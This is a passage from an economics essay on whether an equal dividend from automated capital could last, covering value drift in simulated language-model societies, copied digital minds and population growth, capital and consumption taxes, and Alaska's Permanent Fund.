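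Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real people is weaker. They analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages were. The trend in variety bent downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

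They call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. What people type to a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they believe. Someone who starts using it mainly for homework may raise fewer political ideas even if their politics haven't changed.

### Can language models stand in for society?

Tomašev and colleagues suggest testing their results next on simulated societies of language-model agents, like the ones Qiu and colleagues used. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, give a reason for caution. They based about 1,200 characters on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Each character had a respondent's background and a position on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from concern with security to concern with self-expression. Three language models played the characters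 in 3,895 conversations on subjects such as unemployment benefits and the retirement age.

Another language model judged which values the characters expressed. In their first two conversations, only 32 to 45 per cent clearly expressed their assigned values, depending on the model that played them. Only 2 to 6 per cent drifted over the rest of their conversations, but the simulated society still ended up very different from the real one. The share of characters with moderate positions on both scales fell from 19.8 per cent as assigned to between 7 and 13 per cent at the end, while the share in the traditional and security-minded group rose from 10.3 per cent to between 18 and 39 per cent.

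The agents ended up more traditional and anxious than assigned mostly because the models failed to adopt their assigned values, so a researcher who compared only the assigned and final values might wrongly attribute the change to debate. The percentages are approximate because the judging model agreed only moderately with human judges, and Atif and colleagues make no claim about how real people's values change. They also gave the agents their values through written instructions, which may be a weaker method than training. The study still matters to anyone who wants an AI trustee to defend equal dividends for centuries, because regular checks for drift would be no use if the trustee had never adopted the intended values.

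Experiments on people would be more informative than either kind of simulation. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies, so researchers could randomly assign users different versions and compare their opinions later. Such a trial could measure the pull that Tomašev and colleagues had to assume, at least over a few months or years.

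## Would growing numbers of people or digital minds use up the surplus?

Even if every generation stayed loyal to a national dividend, the payment would shrink if the number of people claiming it grew faster than the income behind it. Thomas Malthus made the general argument in 1798: when people have more to live on they raise more children, and the extra mouths eventually absorb the gain. For a dividend, this becomes a race between two growth rates. If the income behind it grows at a rate *g* a year and the number of claimants at a rate *n*, a payment that starts at *d*₀ becomes, after *t* years,

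$$d_t = d_0\left(\frac{1+g}{1+n}\right)^{t}$$

so it rises only while *g* is greater than *n*.

Suppose the dividend starts at $100,000 per claimant and the income behind it grows by 20 per cent a year. If the number of claimants grows by 1 per cent a year, roughly as the world's population does now, each will receive about $3.1 million after twenty years. But some claimants might be digital minds, which are AI systems or emulations of human brains that run on computers. Making another takes only a copy of the software and a machine to run it on, so the number of claimants could double every year. Each would then receive less than $4 after twenty years.

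| Years | All claimants grow by 1% a year | All double every year | One in a million doubles every year, the rest grow by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $561,000 | $605 | $560,000 |
| 20 | $3.1 million | $3.66 | $1.7 million |
| 30 | $17.6 million | 2 cents | $22,000 |

In the last column, almost nobody makes copies. Nobody would notice the few who did for the first decade, but after forty years the dividend would be $134.

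An AI system that runs a factory and claims nothing adds to *g* without adding to *n*, so the answer depends heavily on which minds count as claimants. *g* also cannot stay at 20 per cent for ever. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to earn nearly all income if the world approaches technological maturity and fills up with robot factories. Settling space would help only for a time. Settlers who spread out in every direction at a constant speed would hold a volume that grew with the cube of time. That volume would be growing by 1 per cent a year after 300 years and by 0.1 per cent a year after 3,000, so even slow population growth would eventually outpace it.

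### The lawyer who copies herself

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposes that engineers learn to model a brain piece by piece before anyone can write human-level AI from scratch. The result is an "upload", software that acts just as the original person would. His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more copies of her. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living on what it could earn. The copy could even start out owing a loan for its brain and body.

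Every copy would reason the same way about the next offer, so copying would continue until lawyers' pay fell to the lowest income she would accept. A few such lawyers could set the wage for the whole profession, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers might be copies of one woman. People who had only their wages would lose, but total wealth would rise, and Hanson argues that people who owned a bit of everything, including the firms that made the loans, could stop working and get steadily richer.

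Hanson's uploads work for a living, so copying stops when wages no longer cover the cost of living. After full automation there might be no wages, but an equal dividend could pay for the copies instead. If each new mind received $100,000 a year and cost $100 a year to house and power, an investor could fund its creation in return for most of the difference. A larger dividend would give people more reason to create new recipients. A ban on borrowing against the dividend would discourage investors, but not someone who simply wanted more copies of herself.

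Digital minds might also survive on payments too small to feed a person. Hanson calculates that an upload in a body 7 millimetres tall, thinking about 260 times as fast as we do, might use 16 watts. He assumes tiny mechanical computers that nobody has built. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the upload's electricity would cost about $14 a year. In the table's middle column, the dividend falls to $1,000 after nine years and to $14 after about seventeen. If electricity were their main expense, uploads could keep multiplying for about eight years after people could no longer live on the dividend.

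In *The Age of Em*, his book on emulated minds, Hanson suggests that the world economy might double every few weeks. That would easily outpace a population that doubled once a year, but emulated minds could multiply as fast as factories built hardware for them. A reviewer at Econlib (2016) accepted brain emulation as a premise but complained that the book's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". The basic argument depends on far fewer assumptions than the book does. If copying is cheap, a few minds want to do it, and nobody stops them or makes them bear the cost, an equal dividend will shrink.

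### Minds without frills

If minds that like copying themselves produce copies that like it too, they soon become the majority. Hanson expects the first winners to be capable people who value life even when it is hard and will work for very little. Lenders would speed this up by seeking them out. But he doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because those who copied recklessly would run out of money. In the long run, the most successful would be those who got the highest return on all their spending, including spending on rest. They would give up any "frills" that didn't make them more productive, and they might regard the deletion of a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a night of drinking.

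Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers where such competition could end. People may have evolved their taste for music, humour and play partly because these are hard-to-fake displays of health and intelligence. Future minds might be able to prove their abilities with fewer resources, and those that did nothing but work would then have the advantage. In a worse case, uploads replace one part of their minds after another with standard modules that do the job better, until nobody conscious is left to enjoy the wealth, even though the economy could keep growing.

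Losing this competition wouldn't necessarily make anyone poor. A person who owned a fortune and never copied herself could keep it while her share of total wealth shrank, much as it would if other people saved more patiently than she did. Hanson describes such people as leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". Population growth threatens a common dividend more than a private fortune, because each new claimant slightly reduces everyone else's payment.

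Hanson thinks plenty is unusual in any case. His essay *This Is the Dreamtime*, which he revisited fifteen years later on his blog Overcoming Bias, argued that our distant ancestors lived nearer to subsistence than we do and that our distant descendants will too. In his view, we are rich enough to survive acting on false beliefs and on values that don't increase our numbers. Some evidence supports the claim about ancestors. *The Population Paradox* (Estrada, 2019) reports that population growth was close to zero for most of the past 150,000 years, although the twentieth-century groups most like our ancestors were growing. Something must have kept cutting numbers back, but the growth rates alone don't show whether it was hunger, disease or violence. The claim about descendants is a forecast that depends on nobody controlling how minds reproduce.

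### Large families and equal shares

Human families grow far more slowly than copied minds could, but equal shares per person might still favour the largest families. In a big family today, each child inherits less, and parents have less to spend on each child's education, which lowers the child's future pay. After full automation, education would no longer raise anyone's pay. Trammell and Patel argue that if governments also permanently capped the ratio of the highest income to the median, the groups with the highest birth rates could eventually receive most of the income. If two groups started at equal size, and couples in one had four children while couples in the other had two, the first group would be 32 times as large after five generations and would collect 32 times as much in total from an equal dividend per person. Trammell and Patel leave open whether this would be bad.

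The argument requires large families to produce children who want large families. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, cite estimates that genes explain 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in family size in modern populations, and use 30 per cent. Their model relies on the fact that more children come from big families than from small ones. If one couple has one child and another has three, the couples average two children, but the four children come from families that average 2.5. Fertility then changes in each generation by

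$$\Delta f = h^2(\theta - f)$$

where *f* is the average number of children per woman, θ is the average family size counted from the children's side, and *h*² is the fraction of the variation that genes explain. The paper assumes a spread of family sizes for which θ is always one more than *f*. With *h*² at 0.3, fertility in countries that have already moved to small families therefore rises by about 0.3 children per generation. By the end of the century, European women would have 2.46 children each instead of the 1.83 in a standard projection, and the world would have 12.4 billion people instead of 11.3 billion.

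Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) point out in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that a model in which fertility always rises fits the recent past badly. Fertility in developed countries has not risen steadily over the past half century. In 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they studied, women born in later decades had fewer children by the age of 30. In India, the same was true of all sixteen groups they compared. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20 per cent fewer children over their lifetimes than women born in the 1940s.

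Their other objection is that children often don't follow their parents. If women in a high-fertility group have *F* daughters each, and a fraction *p* of those daughters also have large families, the group shrinks without recruits whenever

$$pF < 1$$

If women with large families have 1.2 daughters each and 80 per cent of those daughters follow their mothers, *pF* is 0.96. In the paper's example, other women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters switch to large families. Even with these switches, the population shrinks by about 1.3 per cent per generation.

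So inherited fertility doesn't guarantee growth, and a co-author of the heritability paper has agreed, in a reply on Overcoming Bias, that it is fair to ask whether fertility will rise back above replacement. But under the same condition, a group with very high fertility can grow while keeping only a small share of its children. Hanson noted in 1994 that the Hutterites, an American religious community, had averaged nine children per family for a century. With 4.5 daughters per family, such a group would grow even if only a quarter of them stayed, unless its birth rate also fell.

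Even if every child stayed, a population with nine children per family would grow by only about 5 per cent a year. Human births therefore don't threaten a dividend growing by 20 per cent a year, though they could when economic growth slowed. Relying on low fertility also has a drawback, because at 1.6 children per woman each generation is about a quarter smaller than the last. And it wouldn't work for digital minds, because a copy starts out with exactly its original's wish to make copies. For digital minds, *p* is close to 1, and *F* can be as large as the supply of hardware allows.

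### Fewer copies or fewer shares

A government could license copying, as some countries license fertility treatment. Hanson doubts that a ban would work without a world government or strong treaties, because some country would allow copying and others might hide it with encryption. As the table shows, one copier in a million is enough to ruin the dividend within a few decades, so enforcement would have to be very thorough. Inspectors might need to know what was running on every large computer, including private ones. They would also have reason to look for pirates, who could steal one copy of a person, make millions more and torture them into working. A strict limit would also prevent many lives that the minds living them would have valued.

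A government could instead issue a fixed number of shares, one for each person alive at the start, and let each line of descendants divide its own share. After twenty years, someone who had made no copies and had no children would receive $3.8 million a year, while someone who had doubled their number every year would have about a million copies receiving $3.66 each. The table shows the same $3.66, but here only the copier's own line would be reduced to it. Investors would have no reason to manufacture claimants, and nobody would need to search for hidden copies to protect the fund.

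If parents' shares were divided among their children, children in large families would get less. A couple's four children would each get half a share, and if those children each had four children with partners who also had half a share, each grandchild would get a quarter. Income would depend on how many children a person's great-grandparents had, which is close to the inherited inequality that a common dividend is meant to prevent. Giving a full share to every human child and none to copies would solve that problem, but it would create a class of minds with no share at all.

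Hanson would rather tax copies than forbid them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. But he concedes in a footnote that, if each copy counts as a person, this would be a tax on the poor "paid to the relatively rich".

Bostrom thinks that under some conditions only global coordination could stop evolution from eliminating what people value. A single authority could tax minds that did nothing but grow and subsidise those that also spent time on other things. It would have to act before the fastest growers became too strong to tax. It could also make a bad social order permanent.

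### What would new minds be owed?

Most of these limits give new minds a weaker claim than existing people have. Some people will doubt that an upload feels anything, as Hanson says, but it will act as if it does, and many others will believe that it does. If they are right, a copy without a share deserves its poverty no more than a child born to poor parents does.

Hanson replies that highly copied minds would have chosen their situation, since they would rather be many and poor than one and rich. A new copy would agree with that choice because it has the same mind as the person who made it, but it may feel differently after ten years of hard work. The argument is even weaker for a mind whose maker designed it to be content with very little. Some philosophers also question whether crowding would be a loss at all. They think a thousand poor minds could be better than one rich mind if all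 their lives are worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the extreme version of this view the "repugnant conclusion".

But if every new mind had a full claim, anyone could drain the fund by making new minds, and could win elections the same way. If one person and all their copies were copied once a year, after 33 years there would be more copies than there are people alive today. Hanson expects that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes, perhaps with large families of copies sending representatives to the legislature. He also warns against banishing uploads or treating them as property, because sharply segregated classes tend to rebel. A country that made billions of minds and gave them neither votes nor shares could protect its citizens' dividend for a while, but it would risk a revolt.

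The fairest rule would probably require whoever makes a mind to provide for it, as the law already requires of parents. At a 20 per cent return, a maker could secure a new mind an income of $100,000 a year by giving it $500,000 of capital at creation. The common fund would lose nothing, the new mind would not be poor, and the number of minds could grow only as fast as makers could afford to fund them. But mostly the rich would be able to multiply, and some makers would try to avoid paying by hiding their copies, so inspectors would still need to find out where minds were running.

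## Which taxes and ownership rules would keep the gains spread?

Requiring makers to endow new minds would stop newcomers from draining a common fund, but the fund could still lose ground to private fortunes, even if it reinvested most of its return. Suppose a public fund owns half of a country's capital when wages stop mattering, and all capital returns 20 per cent a year. The fund pays a quarter of its return to citizens and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 15 per cent a year. Private owners reinvest 90 per cent of their return, so their capital grows by 18 per cent. After *t* years, the fund's share of all capital is

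$$\frac{1.15^{t}}{1.15^{t}+1.18^{t}}$$

which is 32 per cent after thirty years and 7 per cent after a century. Nobody has raided the fund, and its dividend has grown by 15 per cent every year. Citizens could be living very well while nearly all the country's property, and the influence that comes with it, passed into private hands.

The fund could keep its share by paying out less, or the government could tax private capital and give the fund the proceeds.

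| Rule | Fund's share after 30 years | After 100 years | First dividend per $100 in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay out a quarter of the return | 32% | 7% | $5 |
| Pay out a tenth | 50% | 50% | $2 |
| Pay out a quarter, and receive a yearly levy of about 1.3% on private capital | 50% | 50% | $5 |

Paying out a tenth gives citizens less at first, but after 36 years their dividend is larger than under the more generous rule. The one-tenth payout protects the fund's share only while private owners reinvest no more than 90 per cent. If they reinvested 95 per cent, the fund would fall behind again. The levy allows a larger dividend from the start, but the government has to collect it every year as long as private owners save more than the fund does.

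### Taxing what people spend

A simple way to test any tax is to apply it to the two families from the earlier example, who start equally rich and reinvest 90 and 60 per cent of their returns. The next table assumes a 20 per cent return and that each family keeps reinvesting its own fraction of its after-tax income, unless a rule forces it to spend more. The table leaves out how the government uses the revenue.

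| Rule | Growth of the thriftier fortune | Growth of the other | Ratio after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 18% | 12% | 185 |
| 100% tax on all spending | 18% | 12% | 185 |
| 50% tax on all income from capital | 9% | 6% | 16 |
| Yearly tax of 5.1% on the larger fortune only | 12% | 12% | 1 |
| Everyone must spend at least 40% of their return | 12% | 12% | 1 |

A flat tax on spending makes no difference to the ratio. At a rate of 100 per cent, half of what a family spends goes to the government, but the money it reinvests grows as before. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, prove that a constant consumption tax at rate τ is equivalent to taxing wages and existing wealth at a rate of

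$$\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}$$

with the tax on wealth collected only once. If τ is 100 per cent, this rate is 50 per cent. Someone with $1 million can buy $500,000 worth of goods under either system. Once wages have gone, only the one-off levy on wealth is left, and halving every fortune once doesn't change how many times richer one family is than another.

A consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because it takes the same fraction whether people spend now or later. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend it as the main source of revenue while people are still the main consumers. They calculate that it could replace all current American taxes at a rate of about 37.5 per cent. If a government kept raising the rate and paid the proceeds out equally, people's consumption would approach complete equality even if a few families still owned nearly everything, at least until evasion became too easy.

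Trammell and Patel argue that ownership would eventually become completely concentrated under a consumption tax that funds payments to the public. Large pools of capital earn higher returns than small ones, so small owners would gain by handing their capital to a big investor in return for part of the income. This conclusion is less secure if people save their payments and earn the same returns as the rich. In that case, if a small group reinvested 90 per cent of its returns and everyone else saved 60 per cent of all their income, including the payments, a 100 per cent consumption tax would leave everyone else with about a fifth of all capital in the long run.

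A progressive consumption tax, with higher rates for bigger spenders, could take much more from the rich. But owners who expected a later government to cut the rates could delay their spending and keep control of their capital in the meantime.

### Taxing what people own

Taxing all capital income at 50 per cent cuts the ratio from 185 to 16, but it does so by slowing the growth of both families' wealth. Today, a rich country that saves less ends up with less equipment per worker, but its long-run growth needn't slow, because it comes mainly from better technology. After full automation, machines can build more machines without workers, so the economy's growth rate is roughly the return on capital multiplied by the fraction of that return people reinvest.

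For example, if capital returns 20 per cent and owners reinvest 90 per cent of that, the economy grows by 18 per cent a year. A tax that took a quarter of the return would cut growth to 13.5 per cent if the recipients spent all the revenue. After fifty years, the economy would be a seventh of its untaxed size. If the recipients reinvested 60 per cent of the revenue, growth would be 16.5 per cent and the economy would be about half its untaxed size.

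Trammell and Patel accept this drawback because they think a progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to limit inequality. In the table, an annual tax of 5.1 per cent on the larger fortune is enough to stop it growing faster than the smaller one. Unlike redistributing consumption, redistributing capital also spreads the power that comes with ownership. They think that if a country doesn't care about spreading power, it might as well let the state own all the capital and share the income equally. The economy wouldn't need central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could still compete with one another under state ownership, but whoever controlled the state would control everything.

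Taxing inheritances might do less harm to saving. People seem to care less about what their heirs will receive than about what they will spend themselves. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that about half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. They suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every newborn. The rates would have to be high when returns were high. If the thriftier family passed on its fortune every thirty years, a 35 per cent tax would bring it back level with the other family at a 5 per cent return, but a 20 per cent return would require a 79 per cent tax. An inheritance tax would also miss owners who never died and, unless the law covered them, trusts that never paid out their capital.

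American foundations already have to spend a minimum fraction of their assets each year, and governments could impose a similar rule on individuals. If the government confiscated whatever part of the minimum people failed to spend, the rule would amount to a 100 per cent tax on saving above a limit. It would be simple, and politicians wouldn't have to call it a tax. Some owners would try to count research or other spending that resembles investment towards the minimum, and the rule would slow growth by design. Trammell and Patel add that poor families might need the opposite rule, a maximum rate of spending, so that they didn't run down assets their descendants would need.

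They also suggest making it easier for banks to invest small savers' deposits in fast-growing companies, and taxing private companies more than listed ones. These measures could narrow the gap in returns, but wouldn't stop people who saved more from pulling ahead.

### If AI systems own the capital

All these taxes depend on the rich eventually spending their money or leaving it to somebody. Korinek and Lockwood consider an economy in which AI systems own all the capital and use part of its output for their own purposes. A tax on human consumption would raise little there, or in an economy where a few human owners had all they wanted and reinvested nearly everything, so the government would have to tax the capital directly.

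They compare the capital to a tree that people can harvest. Taking more this year leaves a smaller tree next year. If people's well-being rises with the logarithm of what they consume, the best constant tax is

$$\tau = 1-\beta$$

where β is how much people value next year's well-being relative to this year's. A typical estimate for β is 0.96, which gives a tax of 4 per cent of the capital stock a year. If the capital would grow by 20 per cent without the tax, it would still grow by about 15 per cent with it. If people are less willing to give up consumption now for more later, the best rate rises to about 11 per cent and growth falls to about 7 per cent.

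The calculation treats humanity as one person, so it doesn't cover how people would divide the proceeds. It also assumes that a human government could still collect taxes from the AI systems. Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the paper.

### How capital escapes

Owners can avoid a national tax by investing abroad. They don't have to ship their existing machines there, because they can build the replacements abroad as the old ones wear out.

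Suppose an investor has $100 billion of equipment in each of two countries, and one country raises its tax. She maintains her equipment in both but invests all her profits in the low-tax country. With a return of 5 per cent, it takes over eight years for the low-tax country to have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one. With a return of 100 per cent, she earns $200 billion in the first year, so the low-tax country ends the year with $300 billion of her capital, while the high-tax one still has $100 billion.

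Fast depreciation has a similar effect even when returns are low. If equipment loses 30 per cent of its value each year, as AI chips may, and she replaces all the lost value in the low-tax country, a 5 per cent return after depreciation is enough to produce a two-to-one split within a year.

Investors would also have more places to build, because robot factories don't need workers nearby. Some factories could eventually operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's borders.

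Governments can pressure tax havens today because havens have small populations and therefore small economies. In 2010, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America if they didn't report their American customers, and Trammell and Patel credit the threat with ending Swiss banking secrecy. After full automation, a small population might not keep a haven's economy small. If a haven started with 1 per cent of the world's capital and attracted all new investment at a 20 per cent return, it would have more capital than all other countries combined in under four years. By then, it might be strong enough to ignore sanctions or threaten the countries imposing them.

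A treaty would therefore have to come early and cover every place where robots could work. It would need a minimum tax rate, inspectors who could find out who owned what, and penalties that governments were sure to impose even at a loss to themselves. Trammell and Patel express a "tenuous hope" that AI could help with monitoring and make such commitments credible. They are even less optimistic that rich countries would use a global tax to support poor ones.

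### Land and minerals

Economists have long favoured taxing land and other natural resources, because nobody can move land abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount available. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits, monopoly profits and perhaps unique datasets to the list. They warn that the supply of some of these is less fixed than it looks. For example, high taxes on known mineral deposits could stop companies from looking for new ones.

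A resource tax can't raise more than the resource earns, because nobody would want to own land that cost more in tax than it brought in as rent. If national income grew from 100 to 5,000, as in the first section's example, and natural resources still earned about 5 per cent of it, a tax that took all of that would raise 250, two and a half times the country's original income. Shared equally, that could be plenty to live on. But if a tiny group kept the other 95 per cent, the Gini coefficient for income would still be about 0.95.

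Urban land would raise the limit for a while, because its rent depends on how close it is to people and businesses. A land tax might do little about inequality for decades, but it could become the most important tax if robot factories eventually filled the world and nearly all income came from resources.

### Taxing AI services

Several American politicians and businesspeople proposed a "token tax" in 2026. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and AI companies bill by the token. The price of a token has been falling about 200-fold a year, according to a critic quoted in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026). At that pace, a fixed charge set at 10 per cent of the price would be 20 times the price a year later. A percentage tax would avoid this problem. Korinek and Lockwood would accept one on AI services that households buy for themselves, but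 would exempt businesses to avoid discouraging production.

Even a percentage tax might raise less and less revenue. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) analyses an economy that needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and instructions from people or AI. Once AI can do all the thinking, software can spread to every available machine almost at once. Machines then become the scarce input, and their owners receive nearly all income.

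For example, suppose the elasticity of substitution between machines and instructions is 0.5, and each initially earns half of national income. If AI provides all the instructions, a 50 per cent tax on AI services raises a quarter of national income. If the supply of instructions then grows a hundredfold relative to machines, AI's share falls to about 1 per cent and the tax raises only about half a per cent of national income. A tax on chips and robots would keep its base, and so would selling permits to build them. Growiec and colleagues treat these permits as a capital tax that is harder to evade because companies pay before they build.

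This result depends on software growing faster than machines for a very long time. One of the paper's baseline assumptions is that machines and total cognitive work grow at the same rate in the long run, but in its example equations, equal growth would leave their shares of income unchanged. The paper also assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes to output, but a company with a monopoly on the best AI could keep its prices high even when copying the software cost almost nothing.

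Wossnig makes nearly the opposite assumption, that the owners of AI keep collecting licence fees worth about an eighth of national output. He thinks their share could double if AI becomes more essential and its market more concentrated. He finds that token taxes largely miss this income when the owners are abroad. A wealth tax on the country's own residents misses it too, and foreigners eventually own about 70 per cent of the country's capital. A country that imports its AI would do better to tax what foreign AI companies earn from local customers, or to take part of the licence fees before they go abroad. If a country owns the AI, the fees stay at home, where progressive taxes on income and wealth can reach them.

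### Equal payments or equal stakes

The effect of a universal basic income on inequality depends on who pays for it and whether it grows as fast as the economy. If a fixed payment started at 10 per cent of average income and the economy grew by 15 per cent a year, the payment would be worth about 0.01 per cent of average income after fifty years. Growiec and colleagues recommend linking the payment to total income from capital and paying for it with a capital tax. They point out that capital owners would then have a reason to lobby for the payment to grow more slowly.

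Universal basic capital gives people a stake in productive assets as well as the income from them. In one proposal, large companies would transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue everyone an equal "supershare". Each company's contribution could depend on its sales within the country, so it couldn't avoid paying by moving its factories abroad. Growiec and colleagues say that people must not be able to sell their stakes.

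Growiec and colleagues rank universal basic capital and well-indexed payments as the most promising policies. Of the policies they consider, only universal basic capital makes ownership more equal. They say it keeps up with the growing capital stock without any special rule. That is true if the stakes cover all capital, or if the fund reinvests as much of its return as private owners do. The fund that paid out a quarter of its return did neither, so its share fell to 7 per cent. Their framework can't show such a decline because they assume that, without new policies, inequality in each kind of property stays constant. They leave people's preferences unspecified and describe their conclusions as general tendencies, without predicting amounts.

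Wossnig's simulation includes many individual households whose wealth can diverge. Without intervention, the Gini coefficient for household wealth settles at about 0.63. Taxes on wealth reduce it to about 0.15, while an income tax that pays for a universal basic income leaves it near 0.63. These figures measure only wealth, so an income tax could still make living standards much more equal without changing who owned the shares.

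The result also depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, fortunes grow apart because some households persistently earn better returns than others, and a wealth tax directly reduces those fortunes. A few households die each year, and poorer newcomers replace them. Wage earners buy shares, which keeps a handful of people from owning everything. After full automation, nobody could buy shares out of wages, and fortunes held in trusts might never break up, so inequality without a tax could be much worse than in the simulation.

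Other assumptions make a wealth tax look safer than it might be. Wossnig assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can and that shares are always worth the book value of the capital behind them, so the tax can't cause a recession or a stock-market crash in his model. He allows for tax avoidance and capital flight, but bases both on how people have responded to past wealth taxes. On that basis, a 5 per cent tax would shrink the taxable amount by about 4 per cent and eventually send a tenth of household shares abroad. Robot factories that can operate anywhere might leave much faster. He presents his results as a ranking of policies under these assumptions, not as forecasts.

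### The case against taxing capital

Albrecht argues that a capital tax would hurt workers as long as wages still mattered. If savers require a 3 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax means machines must return 6 per cent before tax. Investors stop building until machines are scarce enough to earn that much, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less.

Workers can lose more in wages than the tax raises. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, split equally between workers and owners, the elasticity of substitution is 1, and machines never wear out. After the 50 per cent tax, the stock of machines eventually falls to a quarter of its original size and total income falls to 50. Wages fall from 50 to 25 and the tax raises 12.5, so workers have only 37.5 even if they receive all the revenue. Owners' income falls from 50 to 12.5, so incomes are more equal, but both groups are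 poorer than before the tax.

A global treaty wouldn't solve this, because owners could respond by spending their money instead of investing it. Albrecht points out that the easier it is to build and move robots, the more a tax reduces investment. So if Trammell and Patel's predictions about inequality are right, their own remedy would discourage more investment.

This is a good reason not to rely on a heavy capital tax during the transition. The objection changes once wages have almost disappeared. Workers then have little pay to lose, and building fewer machines no longer raises the return on each one, so owners can't shift the tax onto anyone else. But the tax slows growth, so people who live on a public dividend would have to weigh a larger share now against a larger economy later, as in the harvesting problem.

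Economists have also made formal arguments for not taxing capital at all, which the law professor Daniel Hemel reviews in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (2024). The best known, which Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1976, assumes that people work in one period, live on their savings in the next, and differ only in how easily they can earn high wages. A tax on wages already discourages work, and a tax on savings would discourage both work and saving, so the best tax rate on capital is zero. Later economists relaxed some of the assumptions and found that the best rate on capital income ranged from about 2 per cent to over 40 per cent.

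The Atkinson and Stiglitz result, which favors taxing wages rather than capital, is a poor guide to full automation because there would be almost no wages to tax. People would differ mainly in how much they owned. Korinek and Lockwood still prefer taxing consumption to taxing the ordinary return on capital, but they show that some tax on capital is worthwhile if a government can't raise its consumption tax high enough. They are concerned with how much people consume, and the case for taxing capital is stronger if ownership matters for its own sake, as Trammell and Patel think.

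Hemel contrasts the zero-tax result with Stanley Fischer's 1980 result. Once people have saved, a government can take everything and divide it equally without discouraging any of that saving. The best policy would then seem to be a single large levy and a promise never to repeat it. Japan did something like this under Allied occupation in 1946–47, with a top rate of 90 per cent, and an economic boom followed. But savers elsewhere might not believe the promise. And after full automation, one levy wouldn't keep ownership spread for long, because families would go on saving at different rates.

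A promise never to tax capital is hard to believe, because voters gain more from seizing wealth as it becomes more concentrated. Owners know this, and Hemel argues that they may save less because they expect a future levy, even if the current tax is zero. People could therefore save more under a moderate tax they expected to last than under a zero rate they didn't trust.

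## Have public funds and dividends survived political change?

A promise to share the income from capital forever is as hard to believe as a promise never to tax it, because a later government can break either one. Still, a few governments have maintained similar arrangements for decades, and some endowments have lasted for centuries. These cases are the closest thing to direct evidence on how long an AI dividend might last, although they all developed in economies that needed people's work.

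### Alaska's savings and Alaska's dividend

In 1976, when Alaskans expected large oil revenues to enter the state budget, they voted to amend their constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties must go into the fund, and the state may not spend the principal. Changing either rule would require approval by two-thirds of each house of the legislature and then by a majority of voters.

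The fund's earnings have much weaker protection. They go into a separate account that the legislature can spend by a simple majority, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. Since 1982, part of this money has gone to residents as an equal yearly dividend. The legislature had wanted to pay long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck down that plan. State law sets the total payout at half of 21 per cent of the fund's total net income over the past five years, which is about half of an average year's income, and divides it among everyone eligible.

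The legislature followed the formula for over thirty years, until a crash in oil prices left the state short of money. In 2016 it voted $1.362 billion for dividends, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed nearly half of that, so each Alaskan received $1,022. One current and two former legislators sued and lost in the Alaska Supreme Court in 2017 (*Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, published by FindLaw). Alaska's constitution forbids the state to earmark revenue in advance, and the court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for money coming out. The legislature must therefore vote on the dividend each year, and the governor can veto it.

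Politicians have set the amount ever since, and it has fallen further behind the formula. In May 2026 a committee of both houses agreed on $1,000, plus $200 to help with energy bills, as Sabbatini reports in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*. The formula would have given about $3,650. Excluding the energy payment, the dividend would be 27 per cent of the formula amount, down from 51 per cent in 2016, and a family of four would receive about $10,600 less that year than under the formula.

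The fund was worth $89.3 billion in April 2026. Each year the state may withdraw up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value, or about $4 billion for the budget year that began in July 2026. A $1,000 dividend uses 17 per cent of that. Most of the rest pays for public services, and the yearly withdrawal now provides over 66 per cent of the state's general revenue.

Popularity seems to have kept the dividend alive without keeping it large. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship twice by promising full Permanent Fund dividends (PFDs), and candidates were making the same promise in 2026, as the journalist Larry Persily complains in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer* (2026), in the Juneau Empire. But Persily says full dividends would cost about twice what the state spends on public schools, and legislators have to find the money. Even so, the state paid out over $10 billion in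 dividends in ten years.

Keithley (2026) argues in *The fiscal amendment* that the dividend cuts spare high earners, non-residents and oil companies taxes they would otherwise pay. He campaigns for the dividend, but he is right that a cut takes the largest share of income from poor families, because everyone loses the same number of dollars.

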